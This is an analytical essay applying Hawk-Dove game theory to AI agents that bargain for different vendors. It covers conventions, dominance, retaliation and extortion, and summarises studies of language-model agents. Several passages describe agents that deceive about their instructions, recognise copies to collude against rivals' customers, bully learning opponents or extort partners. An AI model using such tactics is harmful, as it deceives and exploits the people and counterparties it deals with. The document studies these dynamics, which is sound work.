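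If each animal can press with any probability, both measures give a rate of (V/C)(1 − r)/(1 + r). Full siblings, with a relatedness of one half, therefore press as often as the agents of two equal vendors. Bergstrom quotes Grafen's remark that inclusive fitness "amazingly happens to give the correct answer" here. Garay, Varga and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix games between full siblings in Mendelian populations*, note that the agreement with Hamilton's inclusive-fitness rule fails when costs and benefits aren't additive. They aren't additive in Hawk-Dove, because an injury requires two hawks.

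The answer changes if every individual must be a pure hawk or a pure dove. *Evolution of Cooperation* gives the condition under which an all-dove population is stable, which in terms of V and C is

r > V/(V + C).

The same threshold applies to a vendor's market share. When V/C is 20%, it is one-sixth. Suppose every agent is a dove and one vendor turns all of its agents into hawks. If the vendor has 5% of the market, its customers' average payoff rises from 1 to 1.7. If it has half the market, their average payoff falls to −1 because its agents often injure each other. With five equal vendors, none gains by switching alone, but with seven, one would. This version, in which a vendor switches all of its agents at once, may suit language models better if most of them are pure types.

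In *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict*, Baker, Dall and Rankin (2012) studied both versions and added Johnstone's eavesdroppers, which attack recent losers and yield to recent winners. Eavesdropping generally made animals more aggressive, but when pure types interacted with close enough relatives, doves took over completely. A public record of past negotiations could similarly weaken large vendors' restraint without eliminating it.

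*Comparative statics of games between relatives* (2006) shows that if the equilibrium strategies are evolutionarily stable, higher relatedness can only raise personal fitness. In the vendor formula, the average payoff likewise rises as the number of vendors falls. With a prize of 2 and a cost of 10, it is 0.98 with two vendors and 0.91 with five, and it approaches 0.8 as the number grows.

Natural selection also compares individuals with their rivals, but relatives show restraint because a hawkish family bears more than its share of the harm it does. Relatedness, as Alger defines it, means that a rare type meets its own kind more often than others meet it. In a market with random meetings, rivals' customers bear the same harm as the vendor's own, so competition for users doesn't favor restraint. It would if each vendor's agents dealt mainly with each other, for example on a marketplace that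 the vendor ran.

### When agents recognize their own vendor

A vendor could give its agents a way to identify each other, such as a private code they exchange before bargaining. Two copies would then share the prize instead of fighting over it. But an agent that knows it isn't facing a copy would no longer have a reason to hold back.

If each vendor wants the best average payoff for its own customers, a meeting between agents of different vendors is an ordinary Hawk-Dove game. If both sides randomize, each plays Hawk with probability V/C, which is 20% here, so 4% of these meetings end in a clash. With two equal vendors, half of all meetings are between rivals, so the overall clash rate is 2%, compared with 0.4% when agents can't recognize copies of themselves. Recognition also lowers the average payoff from 0.98 to 0.9, because agents that can't identify copies hold back against everyone,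 including rivals.

The two vendors may also settle on one always pressing and the other always yielding, which eliminates clashes. With more than two vendors, avoiding clashes this way requires agents to know which rival they are facing, since otherwise two vendors that press against all outsiders would still fight each other.

Such a settlement won't last if users can easily switch vendors. Whatever the market shares, customers of the vendor that presses earn V/2 more per meeting than customers of the vendor that yields, so the yielding vendor must press back or lose its users.

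Recognition makes competition for users much more destructive. Without it, the harm a vendor does falls on its own customers as well as its rivals'. With it, only rivals' customers are on the other side of a fight, and hurting them makes the vendor look better. A similar effect occurs in small animal populations. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* shows that when N individuals compete, each one's success depends on its own payoff minus 1/(N − 1) of its opponent's. Applying the same reasoning to n equal vendors that recognize their own agents gives a pressing rate against rivals of

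(V/C) × n/(n − 2),

up to a maximum of 100%. With five vendors, that is 33%. With two, each gains by pressing more often no matter what the other does, so every meeting between them becomes a clash.

This is how often all meetings end in a clash when V/C is 20% and vendors have equal shares:

| What vendors aim for | Do agents recognize copies? | Two vendors | Five vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average for own customers | No | 0.4% | 1.8% |
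| Best average for own customers | Yes, and rivals randomize | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Best average for own customers | Yes, and one side yields | 0% | 0% |
| Better results than rivals | No | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Better results than rivals | Yes | 50% | 8.9% |

The 50% figure is a limiting case. At that level, customers would lose an average of 1.5 per meeting, and many would stop sending agents into such contests long before it was reached. Even so, a feature that vendors could reasonably advertise as a way to avoid pointless fights might increase fighting in a market with few vendors and strong competition for users.

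Recognition could also help larger vendors grow. If agents from different vendors play Hawk with probability V/C against each other, customers of a vendor with 60% of the market average a payoff of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for its smaller rival's customers, because their agents more often meet copies of themselves, which cooperate. Without recognition, the smaller vendor's customers had the advantage.

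### Choosing an agent as a commitment

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) describes two ways that preferences that don't simply maximize an individual's own payoff can survive. Similar individuals may tend to meet each other, or opponents may be able to see the preferences and respond to them. In the second case, a disposition works as a commitment, which makes a hawkish reputation valuable.

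Economists call the deliberate use of this effect strategic delegation. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) traces it to Thomas Schelling's point that a person can gain by sending someone with different incentives to bargain for them. Typically, the best delegate is less desperate for a deal than the person they represent. Human delegates with the right temperament are hard to find, but developers can in principle shape an AI agent's preferences quite freely. Hadfield and Koh describe a two-stage game in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. They warn that this game could become a race to the bottom that destroys the surplus the agents are bargaining over.

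Alger gives an example with two people fishing the same lake. If both care only about their own payoffs, each puts in 4 units of effort and earns 16. Suppose one is spiteful and counts half of the other's payoff as a loss. If the other can see this, the spiteful person fishes more and earns about 16.02, while the other cuts back and earns about 14.98. Spite therefore spreads when it is rare. But two spiteful people earn only about 14.8 each, less than if neither were spiteful.

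The same thing can happen whenever one side's effort makes extra effort less worthwhile for the other. Hawk-Dove has this property, since pressing gains a side less the more often its opponent presses. But the general result that Alger reports assumes that every pair has a single equilibrium. Hawk-Dove has several, so the result applies there only as a tendency.

In a simple version of the delegation game, each owner either visibly locks an agent into playing hawk or leaves it free to respond. Assume that when two free agents meet, each plays hawk with probability V/C. With a prize V of 2 and a cost C of 10, a locked hawk gets 2 against a free agent, which yields and gets 0. Two locked hawks get −4 each, and two free agents average 0.8 each. The choice of agent is therefore itself a Hawk-Dove game. In a large population of independent owners, the stable share of locked hawks is about 23%.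 Clashes occur in 7.7% of meetings, compared with 4% if nobody can commit, and the average payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.62.

If opponents can't see an agent's disposition, committing the agent to it gains nothing. Alger reports that in that case, under random matching, individuals who maximize their own payoff prevail. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) extends the analysis to separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, and finds that when preferences are almost unobservable, a pair of fixed strategies can be stable only if it is an equilibrium of the real payoffs. That rules out a stable market in which all buyers and sellers play dove, since either side would gain by switching to hawk.

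Agents can also bluff. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) models a population in which the ability to detect others' preferences evolves together with the ability to fake one's own. Stable populations in the model generally reach only efficient outcomes, which is more hopeful than the fishing example suggests.

For AI agents, visibility requires that the opponent know which model it is facing, be able to change its own behavior in response, and have reason to believe that the operator hasn't changed the model's default behavior. A published description of how the model behaves is not enough. For example, a business can tell its agent to claim that it never accepts less than a certain price, while privately allowing it to accept less. Unless a third party can verify the agent's instructions, a sensible opponent will give the claim little weight, because an agent that would accept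 less can easily make the same claim.

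## Do roles, conventions and repeated meetings prevent fights?

Two agents can avoid a fight without a credible commitment if both know which one should yield. They could know this from their roles in the deal, a rule about who came first, or the outcome of earlier fights. Any of these can nearly eliminate fights, but usually one agent gets the prize instead of the two sharing it.

### Buyers against sellers

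Recall that the V/C mix is unstable when buyers' agents meet only sellers' agents. To see this from the payoffs, let x be the share of hawks among buyers' agents and y the share among sellers' agents. A buyer's agent never meets another buyer's agent, so by playing hawk instead of dove it gains

(V − Cy)/2,

and a seller's agent gains (V − Cx)/2. Hawks therefore spread among buyers whenever fewer than V/C of the sellers' agents are hawks, and the same holds in reverse.

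With a prize of 2 and a cost of 10, hawks and doves earn the same when 20% of each side are hawks. Suppose chance moves the buyers to 22% hawks and the sellers to 18%. A hawk now earns 0.1 more than a dove among buyers and 0.1 less among sellers, so the gap widens until all the buyers are hawks and all the sellers are doves.

*Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011) describes the same pattern for two individual learners that play each other repeatedly. In the deterministic version of its model, the learners reach the mixed point only if they start with exactly the same probability of playing hawk.

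The split ends all fighting, but it is hard to call fair. In the earlier market example, where a successful deal is worth 100 tokens, each side averages 42 tokens per meeting at the 40% mix because 16% of deals fail. After the split, every deal succeeds, and the hawks' side gets 70 tokens while the doves' side gets 30. The hawks' side gains the 16 tokens previously lost to failed deals, plus 12 that used to go to the doves' side.

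A small early lead can decide which side wins, but over a very long period the amount of history each side consults may matter more. *Memory Retrieval and Harshness of Conflict in the Hawk-Dove Game* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues, 2021) models two populations whose members respond to a random sample of past play and occasionally make mistakes. If C is more than twice V, the side with the larger samples tends to end up as the hawks. Suppose V/C is 20%. An agent that samples 4 past moves can yield after seeing a single mistaken hawk move, because one in four is more than 20%, while an agent that samples 12 would have to see three. When C is less than twice V, the side with the smaller samples has the advantage. A retailer's agents will usually have more past deals to consult than a household's, so the model would favor the retailer when breakdowns are costly enough to put C above twice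 V, though this outcome may take longer to emerge than any real market lasts.

Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021), in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, doubt that markets split this way. They point out that when people bargain over a house, the two sides typically divide the gains fairly evenly and talks often fail. They attribute this to people judging the other side from a few cases. The split did emerge in two laboratory tests they cite, but players in both were shown the exact payoff of each action.

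Small samples can undo a split. Suppose nearly all buyers are hawks, nearly all sellers are doves, and V/C is again 20%. A new seller who looks at one past buyer and happens to see a dove will play hawk. A new buyer who looks at four sellers and sees one hawk will play dove. If half of the newcomers on each side look at one opponent and half look at four, misjudgments on one side cause more on the other until about 38% of agents on each side are hawks. About 15% of meetings then end in a clash, compared with 4% at the usual mix.

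Whether fights persist depends on the variety in sample sizes. Arigapudi and colleagues show that the market almost always splits if everyone looks at the same number of opponents and that number is at least two. But a small minority with small samples can keep the mix that leads to fights stable, even if everyone else knows exactly how the other side behaves, provided V/C is far enough from a half. A market in which some agents consult platform-wide statistics and others rely on notes from their last deal or two could go on fighting indefinitely.

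### The Bourgeois strategy

Agents that compete for the same resource have no fixed roles, but in any one meeting, one may already hold the resource when the other arrives. An agent that follows the Bourgeois strategy plays hawk when it is the holder and dove when it is the newcomer.

Suppose every agent is equally likely to be in either role. This is what different strategies earn against a Bourgeois opponent:

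| Strategy | Opponent is the holder | Opponent is the newcomer | Average | Average if V = 2, C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | 0 | V | V/2 | 1 |
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V | (3V − C)/4 | −1 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 | V/4 | 0.5 |
| Hawk only as the newcomer | (V − C)/2 | V/2 | (2V − C)/4 | −1.5 |

A hawk does worse than the residents whenever C exceeds V, because (3V − C)/4 is then less than V/2. The other two alternatives always do worse. Bourgeois is therefore evolutionarily stable against all three, and two Bourgeois agents never fight. They each average a payoff of 1.0 per meeting, compared with 0.8 in the stable mix of hawks and doves.

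The convention can also spread from a few agents. At the V/C mix, pressing and yielding have the same expected payoff, so the first agents to follow the rule lose nothing. Once they begin to meet each other, they do better than everyone else. The mix is therefore stable only while agents have no roles or ignore them.

The payoffs don't favor the holder, so the reverse rule, under which the newcomer presses and the holder yields, would be just as stable once everyone followed it. Fairness depends on how often each agent gets the favored role. If all agents take turns as holders, they earn the same. When V is 2, an agent that is the holder in 90% of its meetings earns 1.8 per meeting, and one that is the holder in 10% earns 0.2.

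### Cues for AI agents

A useful cue has to be visible to both agents and point to only one of them. Three candidates are first claim, protocol order and registered ownership.

A first-claim rule suits files, reservations and computing jobs, because the system that manages them can timestamp each request with its own clock. But it rewards speed, and agents may claim resources they don't need yet to become the holder. A protocol-order rule might let whichever agent opened the conversation press its claim. This is easy to check in the message log, but both agents will want to open and may try to do so at the same moment. Registered ownership relies on a record that a third party keeps, such as the listed owner of an account. It is probably the best cue in security disputes, provided the record is current and no intruder has altered it. It doesn't help with things nobody has registered, such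 as the surplus from a new deal.

A cue that agents sometimes misread can be worse than none. Suppose each agent independently mistakes its role with probability e. A clash occurs when the holder reads the cue correctly and the newcomer doesn't, which happens in

e(1 − e)

of meetings. If e is 5%, agents clash in 4.75% of meetings, slightly more than the 4% they would have with no cue at all when V/C is 20%.

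Even so, no agent gains by ignoring the cue. An agent that believes it is the holder faces a hawk with probability 2e(1 − e), and playing hawk is its better choice as long as this is below V/C. In the example, the convention remains stable until agents misread the cue about 11% of the time. At that error rate, they clash in 10% of meetings and average 0.5, compared with 0.8 without a convention. The cue improves their average only if the error rate is below about 4%.

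Disagreement between vendors is more serious than random error. One vendor might treat the first agent to send a request as the holder, and another the first to receive a confirmation. In the extreme case, two vendors follow opposite rules, so their agents either both press or both yield, and half of their meetings end in a fight. Agents that follow the more common rule do better, so the smaller group has reason to switch, but a published standard would spare both groups the fights in the meantime.

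### From early fights to a pecking order

Agents that meet repeatedly can use their own history as a cue. Biologists call the result a dominance relationship, in which one animal regularly presses, the other regularly yields, and the two seldom fight. *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* (Hall, Porter and Dawkins, 2019) examines when pairs settle into dominance and when they share. The simulated animals met for 1,000 rounds over a prize worth 1, and one was usually more likely to win a fight. Winning a fight cost 0.1 and losing cost 0.2, 0.6 or 1.2, which corresponds to a C of 0.3, 0.7 or 1.3.

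In the first tournaments, seven strategies took account of the animals' relative strength and nine didn't. Only one strategy was stable by itself at all three costs. In that strategy, the stronger animal always plays hawk and the weaker always plays dove, unless even the weaker would rather fight than yield. In that case, they fight constantly if the stronger expects more from fighting than from sharing. Otherwise they share by playing tit for tat (starting as doves and then copying the other's last move).

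Hall and colleagues conclude that sharing is stable only when fights do little harm and the animals are similar in strength, while dominance is stable in most other situations. With this strategy, pairs shared only when C was less than V. In that range, evenly matched animals face a prisoner's dilemma, not Hawk-Dove. When C was 1.3, every pair settled into dominance.

The one exception was at the highest cost, where a population of mostly "Pavlov" players was also stable. A Pavlov player nearly always plays dove if both sides made the same move in the previous round and hawk if they didn't, so two of them mostly share. They earned 94.3 over the whole contest, compared with 99.3 under the dominance strategy.

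Animals that don't know who is stronger have to find out by fighting. In a second set of tournaments, animals updated their estimates after each fight. Several of the strategies that were hardest to displace played hawk every round at first and backed down if they kept losing. The pair stopped fighting after this limited period of assessment, which lasted longer when the two were closer in strength. Some optimism helped, because a strong animal could otherwise give up after one unlucky loss, but the most optimistic strategies did less well when fights did more harm. These learners did badly against animals that share until someone attacks them and then fight forever. This kind of retaliation also matters for defense against exploiters.

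Dominance doesn't require a difference in strength. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained groups of six agents to play Chicken. The agents were small neural networks that learned from rewards, not language models. In each episode they met in random pairs, and each knew only which opponent it faced. A hawk gained 5 against a dove, which lost 2. Two doves got 0 each, and two hawks lost 10 each.

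All 300 groups formed a hierarchy in which one agent in each pair usually pressed and the other usually yielded. The rankings were arbitrary, with 248 different hierarchies across the 300 groups. Only 17 of these hierarchies contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. If the agents had been unable to tell each other apart, the equilibrium for these payoffs would have been 38% hawks, with clashes in about 15% of meetings.

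The payoffs favored this result more than those of the standard Hawk-Dove game would. The pair gained 3 in total when one agent pressed and the other yielded, but nothing when both played dove. In the standard game, the pair gains a total of V in either case.

Rachum and colleagues also tested what maintains a hierarchy. As they replaced the opponent's identity with a random number in a larger share of episodes, the two agents in a pair differed less in aggressiveness. They also put two trained agents in a group with four untrained newcomers. The newcomers' relationships with one another matched the old hierarchy in a median of 80% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. A newcomer that challenged the wrong trained agent usually ended up in a clash, and these punishments spread the hierarchy. In preliminary runs with faster learning, agents held a rank for a while and then moved to another.

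### Language models in repeated games

Language models don't necessarily find any of these arrangements. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small open models each play against a copy of itself for ten rounds. One of the games was Snowdrift, which ranks the outcomes in the same order as Hawk-Dove. Two doves got 3 points each, a hawk that met a dove got 5 while the dove got 1, and two hawks got nothing.

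Both agents switched moves after every round in 583 of 600 Qwen pairs and 526 of 599 Granite pairs. If they had taken turns as the hawk, each would have averaged 3 points, the same as by sharing every time. But in 88% of these Qwen pairs and 80% of these Granite pairs, both agents yielded in one round and clashed in the next, so each averaged 1.5 points.

When the agents could exchange one nonbinding sentence before each round, Qwen's switching rate in Snowdrift fell from 99.5% to 12.6%, and Granite's from 98.5% to 19.1%. Across the four games in the study, mutual cooperation rose by 26 to 30 percentage points and payoffs also rose, so the agents moved toward sharing rather than dominance.

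This is weak evidence about agents from different developers, because every model faced only itself. Little distinguishes copies with the same history, so it is hard for one to take the lead. The switching may not have been strategic, because a tendency to avoid repeating the last answer would produce the same pattern, as Lorè and colleagues acknowledge. Larger models may behave differently.

### What breaks these arrangements

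| Arrangement | What it needs | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| One side presses, the other yields | Fixed roles and good information about the other side | Agents that judge from a few cases |
| Bourgeois | A cue that both agents read the same way | Vendors that follow different rules |
| Dominance | Memory and stable identities | Fresh instances, model updates, anonymity |
| Sharing through tit for tat | Memory and stable identities | Fresh instances, anonymity, costly fights between unequal agents |

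Many AI agents start each task as a fresh instance with no memory of earlier ones. If two such agents meet again, neither knows who backed down last time, so they may have to fight again. An operator can solve this by storing a record of past encounters outside the model, but the agent still has to recognize its opponent. A model update can make that record outdated, because the agent's strength or willingness to fight may have changed. Its opponents then have a reason to test it again.

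Frequent resets can cancel the benefit of dominance. At the stable mix with V/C at 20%, agents fight once in every 25 meetings. A dominance relationship therefore reduces fighting only if it lasts more than 25 meetings for each fight needed to establish it. Two purchasing agents that meet once a week and receive a new model every six months would meet 26 times between updates, so a single fight after each update would leave them fighting almost as often as they would without dominance.

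Low-ranked agents also have a reason to erase the record. An agent that always yields to higher-ranked agents gains nothing from meeting them, and if it can easily register under a new name, it gets another chance to be the one that presses. The Bourgeois rule avoids this problem because it does not depend on who the agents are. Anonymous agents with no memory can follow it, as long as the platform shows both the same cue.

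## Can agents built to exploit invade a population of predictable doves?

Agents with no cue or memory to tell them which one should yield can still avoid every fight if they all play dove. Each then averages V/2, the highest average a whole population can get in this game. But a lone hawk among them gets V, so hawks can always invade a population of pure doves, no matter how damaging fights are.

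### How quickly hawks spread

Suppose that the prize is 2, the cost of a fight is 10, and 1% of the agents are hawks. Suppose also that each strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff. If p is the hawks' share in one round, their share in the next is

p × (2 − 6p)/(1 − 5p²),

where 2 − 6p is a hawk's average payoff and 1 − 5p² is the average for the whole population. Hawks reach 1.9% after one round, then 3.7%, 6.6% and 10.8%. After seven rounds they make up 19.9%, just short of the stable 20%.

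Most of the drop in average payoff comes late. By the fourth round, hawks have multiplied more than tenfold, but the average has fallen only from 1 to 0.94. It approaches 0.8 over the next few rounds. A platform that tracked only average payoffs might not notice the invasion until it was half over.

More harmful fights would reduce the hawks' final share of the population but wouldn't stop them from invading. If C were 1,000, a single hawk would still do better than the doves around it, and hawks would spread until they made up 0.2% of the population.

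### Retaliators as a guard

A retaliator acts as a dove until its opponent attacks and then fights back. It shares the prize with doves and with other retaliators, so in a peaceful population nobody can tell it from a dove by watching it. Let r be the share of retaliators among the peaceful agents. A rare hawk then averages

(1 − r)V + r(V − C)/2,

which is less than the V/2 that everyone else earns if

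r > V/(V + C).

With a prize of 2 and a cost of 10, hawks can invade only if fewer than one-sixth of the agents retaliate. If a tenth retaliate, a hawk averages 1.4 and spreads. If a quarter do, it averages 0.5 and dies out. The same formula gives the market share at which a vendor loses its reason to turn all its doves into hawks, because both thresholds are probabilities of meeting an opponent that fights.

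The protection retaliators provide is fragile, though. Without hawks, doves and retaliators earn the same, so nothing stops the retaliators' share from drifting below the threshold. When hawks do appear, retaliators lose an average of 4 in each meeting with one, while doves get 0. If 30% of the peaceful agents are retaliators and hawks arrive at 1%, the hawks die out within a few rounds, but by then the retaliators' share has fallen to about 29%. A second wave of the same size reduces it slightly more, because hawks take longer to die out when fewer agents resist them.

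Retaliators also can't easily come back. At the stable mix of hawks and doves, a lone retaliator averages 0, whatever the values of V and C, while hawks and doves both earn more. A population that has lost its retaliators would need a large group of agents to start retaliating at once, perhaps because a big vendor changed its default.

If hawks can recognize retaliators, a sensible hawk shares with them and attacks only doves. Retaliators get V/2 from such a hawk and doves get nothing, so retaliation now benefits the retaliator. But doves lose their protection, because hawks no longer attack retaliators by mistake. Those fights hurt the retaliators, but they also made attacking less worthwhile for hawks, which protected doves.

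An agent therefore becomes a target by yielding whatever the other side does, not by being predictable. A retaliator is as predictable as a dove, and it benefits when opponents know its rule. A developer that wants a peaceful agent could publish the rule "share, but fight back if attacked" without attracting hawks. As with any commitment, it is difficult to make opponents believe the rule, because yielding is still the better reply once a hawk has attacked.

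### Exploiters that back down

A hawk is a crude exploiter because it keeps fighting an opponent that resists. The 1973 simulation by Maynard Smith and Price included two more careful exploiters. "Bully" attacks first but switches to harmless tactics if its opponent fights back, and retreats if the opponent attacks again. "Prober-Retaliator" fights back when attacked. Otherwise it is usually peaceful, with a 5% chance of attacking on any move. After such an attack, it keeps attacking unless the opponent retaliates, in which case it returns to peaceful tactics.

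The two peaceful strategies in the simulation, Mouse and Retaliator, averaged 29.0 points against each other and against themselves. The exploiters' scores against them show how many Retaliators a population of Mice needs to keep each exploiter out:

| Exploiter | Points against Mouse | Points against Retaliator | Share of Retaliators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 80.0 | −18.1 | 52% |
| Bully | 80.0 | 11.9 | 75% |
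| Prober-Retaliator | 56.7 | 26.9 | 93% |

The last figure matches Maynard Smith and Price's conclusion that Prober-Retaliator replaces Retaliator as the main type once Mice exceed 7%. All three thresholds are well above one-sixth, partly because the prize in the simulation was large relative to the injury (60 points against 100).

The ability to back down matters even more when fights are very costly. A bully that always escapes unhurt gets V from doves and nothing from retaliators, so it fails only if retaliators make up more than half of the peaceful population. The cost of a fight doesn't affect this threshold, because the bully never has one. A purchasing agent that opens with an outrageous demand and drops it at the first objection is in much the same position, risking a little time and perhaps some goodwill.

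The spread of Bullies, unlike that of Hawks, gives Retaliators an advantage over Mice. A Retaliator averaged 57.1 points against a Bully, compared with 19.5 for a Mouse. Bullies averaged only 41.5 against each other, less than a Hawk, a Retaliator or a Prober-Retaliator earned against them.

Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator evolutionarily stable, but noted that Mouse does equally well against it. Retaliator falls just short of the two-part definition of stability because it also does no better than Mouse against Mice. Maynard Smith and Price expected a population of mostly Retaliators or Prober-Retaliators, with the balance depending on the number of Mice. They added that real populations always contain young, old, sick or injured animals that behave like Mice. Markets for AI agents probably also contain agents that behave like Mice, such as outdated models and agents with carelessly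 written prompts. If so, we should expect exploiters that cooperate most of the time and test each new partner with a small aggressive move.

### Exploiting an opponent that learns

In 2001, Littman and Stone used the name Bully for a strategy against opponents that learn. It picks the move with the highest payoff once the opponent has adapted to it, and keeps playing that move. In Hawk-Dove, Bully plays hawk, because the opponent learns that its best reply is to yield.

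A bully does worse at first, while it is teaching its opponent to yield. Each clash leaves it C/2 worse off than sharing would, and each later round in which the opponent yields leaves it V/2 better off. Making up for one clash therefore takes C/V rounds of yielding, or five in the usual example. If the two agents will meet 100 times, the bully does better than it would by sharing if its opponent gives in after no more than 16 clashes. If both agents are bullies, neither gives in and they keep clashing.

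*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model can steer another's learning in this way. The players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. A "naive learner" saw the rules and the last round's moves, and training updated its weights after every 20-round game to increase its own score. The "shaper" also saw a running count of past outcomes, and its weights changed only after five such games. Training therefore rewarded the shaper for how its behavior affected the opponent's later play.

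When two naive learners played Chicken, each of ten runs settled into one agent going straight and the other swerving. The winner varied, so both averaged 2.00 across the runs. When one player was a shaper, it always won, averaging 2.98 to its opponent's 1.01. It did this by sharply cutting its rate of swerving early in training, which is essentially the bully's method. This worked even against opponents that initially swerved only about a quarter of the time, with scores of 2.95 and 1.05.

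After training, the shaper didn't make play more destructive. The two agents' combined payoff was almost exactly 4 with or without it, so the shaper determined who yielded but didn't change the total. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, it left its opponent worse off than mutual defection would have. Two naive learners ended up defecting and earned 1 each, whereas a shaper earned 3.96 and its opponent earned 0.10. The shaper did this by first keeping its opponent cooperating and then gradually cooperating less itself.

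These results apply to agents that keep learning from the opponents they face. Most deployed models' weights don't change between negotiations, although the models can learn in a looser sense through notes and prompt changes. Garcia Segura and colleagues also tested only one small model, and their agents chose single-word moves and couldn't talk. Their Chicken result is still among the most direct evidence on exploitation, because Chicken is the same game as Hawk-Dove and the victim learned to yield.

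### Extortion and why it limits itself

In 2012, Press and Dyson described a subtler kind of exploiter for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An extortion strategy cooperates just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for its partner, while keeping most of the gain. In the standard scoring, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its victim gets 0. Let x be the extortioner's average payoff over a long game and y its partner's. The extortioner can enforce

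x − 1 = 3(y − 1),

so that its gain over mutual defection is always three times its partner's.

The extortioner does this by choosing its next move at random, with odds that depend on the last round. For example, it can cooperate 85% of the time after mutual cooperation, 50% after only the partner defected, 27% after only the extortioner defected, and never after mutual defection. Against a partner that always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in about 64% of rounds and averages 3.73 per round, while the partner averages 1.91. The partner would earn less by always defecting, because both sides would soon earn 1 per round.

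Two extortioners can't both have three times the other's gain unless both gains are zero, so they earn only 1 each. This is how extortion compares with unconditional cooperation:

| Who meets | Average payoffs |
|---|---|
| Extortioner and cooperator | 3.73 and 1.91 |
| Two cooperators | 3 each |
| Two extortioners | 1 each |

Each round is a prisoner's dilemma, but the choice between extorting and giving in is a Hawk-Dove game because its outcomes rank in the same order, with the extortioner as the hawk. When rare, extortioners spread among unconditional cooperators, but they stop at about 44% of the population because they increasingly meet each other.

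Tit for tat acts as the retaliator here. Against an extortioner, it ends in mutual defection and both earn 1, so extortioners can't invade if more than about 27% of the cooperative agents play tit for tat. It can't punish a defection in the last round, which some language models attempt when they know when the game will end. In 2013, Adami and Hintze and, separately, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund concluded that extortion would not last as the common strategy in a large population.

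For AI agents, this suggests that extortion is a greater danger from a small vendor than from a dominant one, whose agents would often extort each other. That limit would disappear if a vendor's agents could recognize each other and cooperate. They would earn 3 among themselves and still extort everyone else, and an unconditional cooperator could no longer spread at their expense.

### Agents that can read each other's code

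An exploiter has to find out whether its opponent will resist, which can be easier for software agents than for animals. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies games in which agents write programs to play for them, and each program can read the other's source code. The researchers asked language models to predict whether each of 239 prisoner's dilemma programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and descriptive names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code.

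This skill would help an agent find trustworthy partners, but the test doesn't show whether it could find victims. A dove and a retaliator both cooperate with a constant cooperator, so both count as cooperative. An exploiter needs to know what the program does after an attack.

For the games, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the model Kimi K2 one of three instructions. "Payoff-maximizing" agents had to maximize their score. "Cooperative" agents had to do so as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent. "Deceptive" agents could mislead the opponent, including through how they wrote their code. In each of ten rounds, the agents wrote new programs after seeing the opponent's previous program and the results so far. The programs then played ten moves of the prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point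 for any coin, but the opponent loses 2 points if the coin is the opponent's color.

According to a second language model that judged the programs, the deceptive agents tried to exploit opponents most often. They were also the only ones to make much use of feints, but these tactics gained them little. Cooperative agents lost only a moderate number of points to deceptive and payoff-maximizing agents.

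Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then put the average payoffs into the replicator equation. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximizing agents took over from every starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of either cooperative or deceptive agents was stable, so the outcome depended on which type was common at the start. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation survived there because tit for tat is easy to program, whereas a comparable rule for the Coin Game has to keep track of positions and coins.

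None of these agents was a pure dove. The cooperative prompt allowed an agent to defend its score against exploitation, and the judge found that defensive countermeasures were the most common feature of the cooperative agents' programs. The stable cooperative population therefore supports the argument about retaliators, but not unconditional yielding, which the study didn't test. The takeover in the Coin Game shows that being willing to retaliate is not enough if the agent can't work out how to do it. Both findings rest on one model and on calculated growth rates, not on evolutionary tournaments in which successful agents multiply.

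### Mixed groups of commercial models

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an invasion test with models from different developers. Groups of five agents played ten rounds. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then chose its actual move, which could differ from the announcement. Some groups contained only GPT-5.2, only Claude Opus 4.6 or only Llama 4 Maverick. In others, one or two agents ran on a different model from the rest. Each combination played 20 times.

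Two of the six games matter most here. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. Each person always does better by ordering the expensive dish, because the others cover most of the extra cost, so the game is a five-player prisoner's dilemma. In the El Farol game, each agent decides whether to go to a bar. Those who go get 10 each if fewer than half go and −5 each if more do, while anyone who stays home gets 0. El Farol is closer to Hawk-Dove, since going is the best choice only if enough of the others stay away.

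To see which models could invade, compare what a single newcomer earns when it announces first with what the residents earn among themselves:

| Newcomer | Residents | Diner's: newcomer | Diner's: residents alone | El Farol: newcomer | El Farol: residents alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Llama | 4.15 | 2.99 | 1.30 | 0.01 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 2.99 | 7.40 | 0.01 |
| Llama | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.00 | 1.34 | −0.88 |
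| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.00 | −0.35 | 0.71 |

In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Claude could each invade a population of Llamas, but Llama could not invade a population of either. Groups of Llamas did better than groups of either rival model because they nearly always ordered the cheap dish. This also made them easy to exploit. The payoffs imply that when a GPT-5.2 or Claude agent joined four Llamas, the Llamas kept ordering the cheap dish more than 80% of the time. They hardly retaliated, even though they had ten rounds and a record of what everyone had done.

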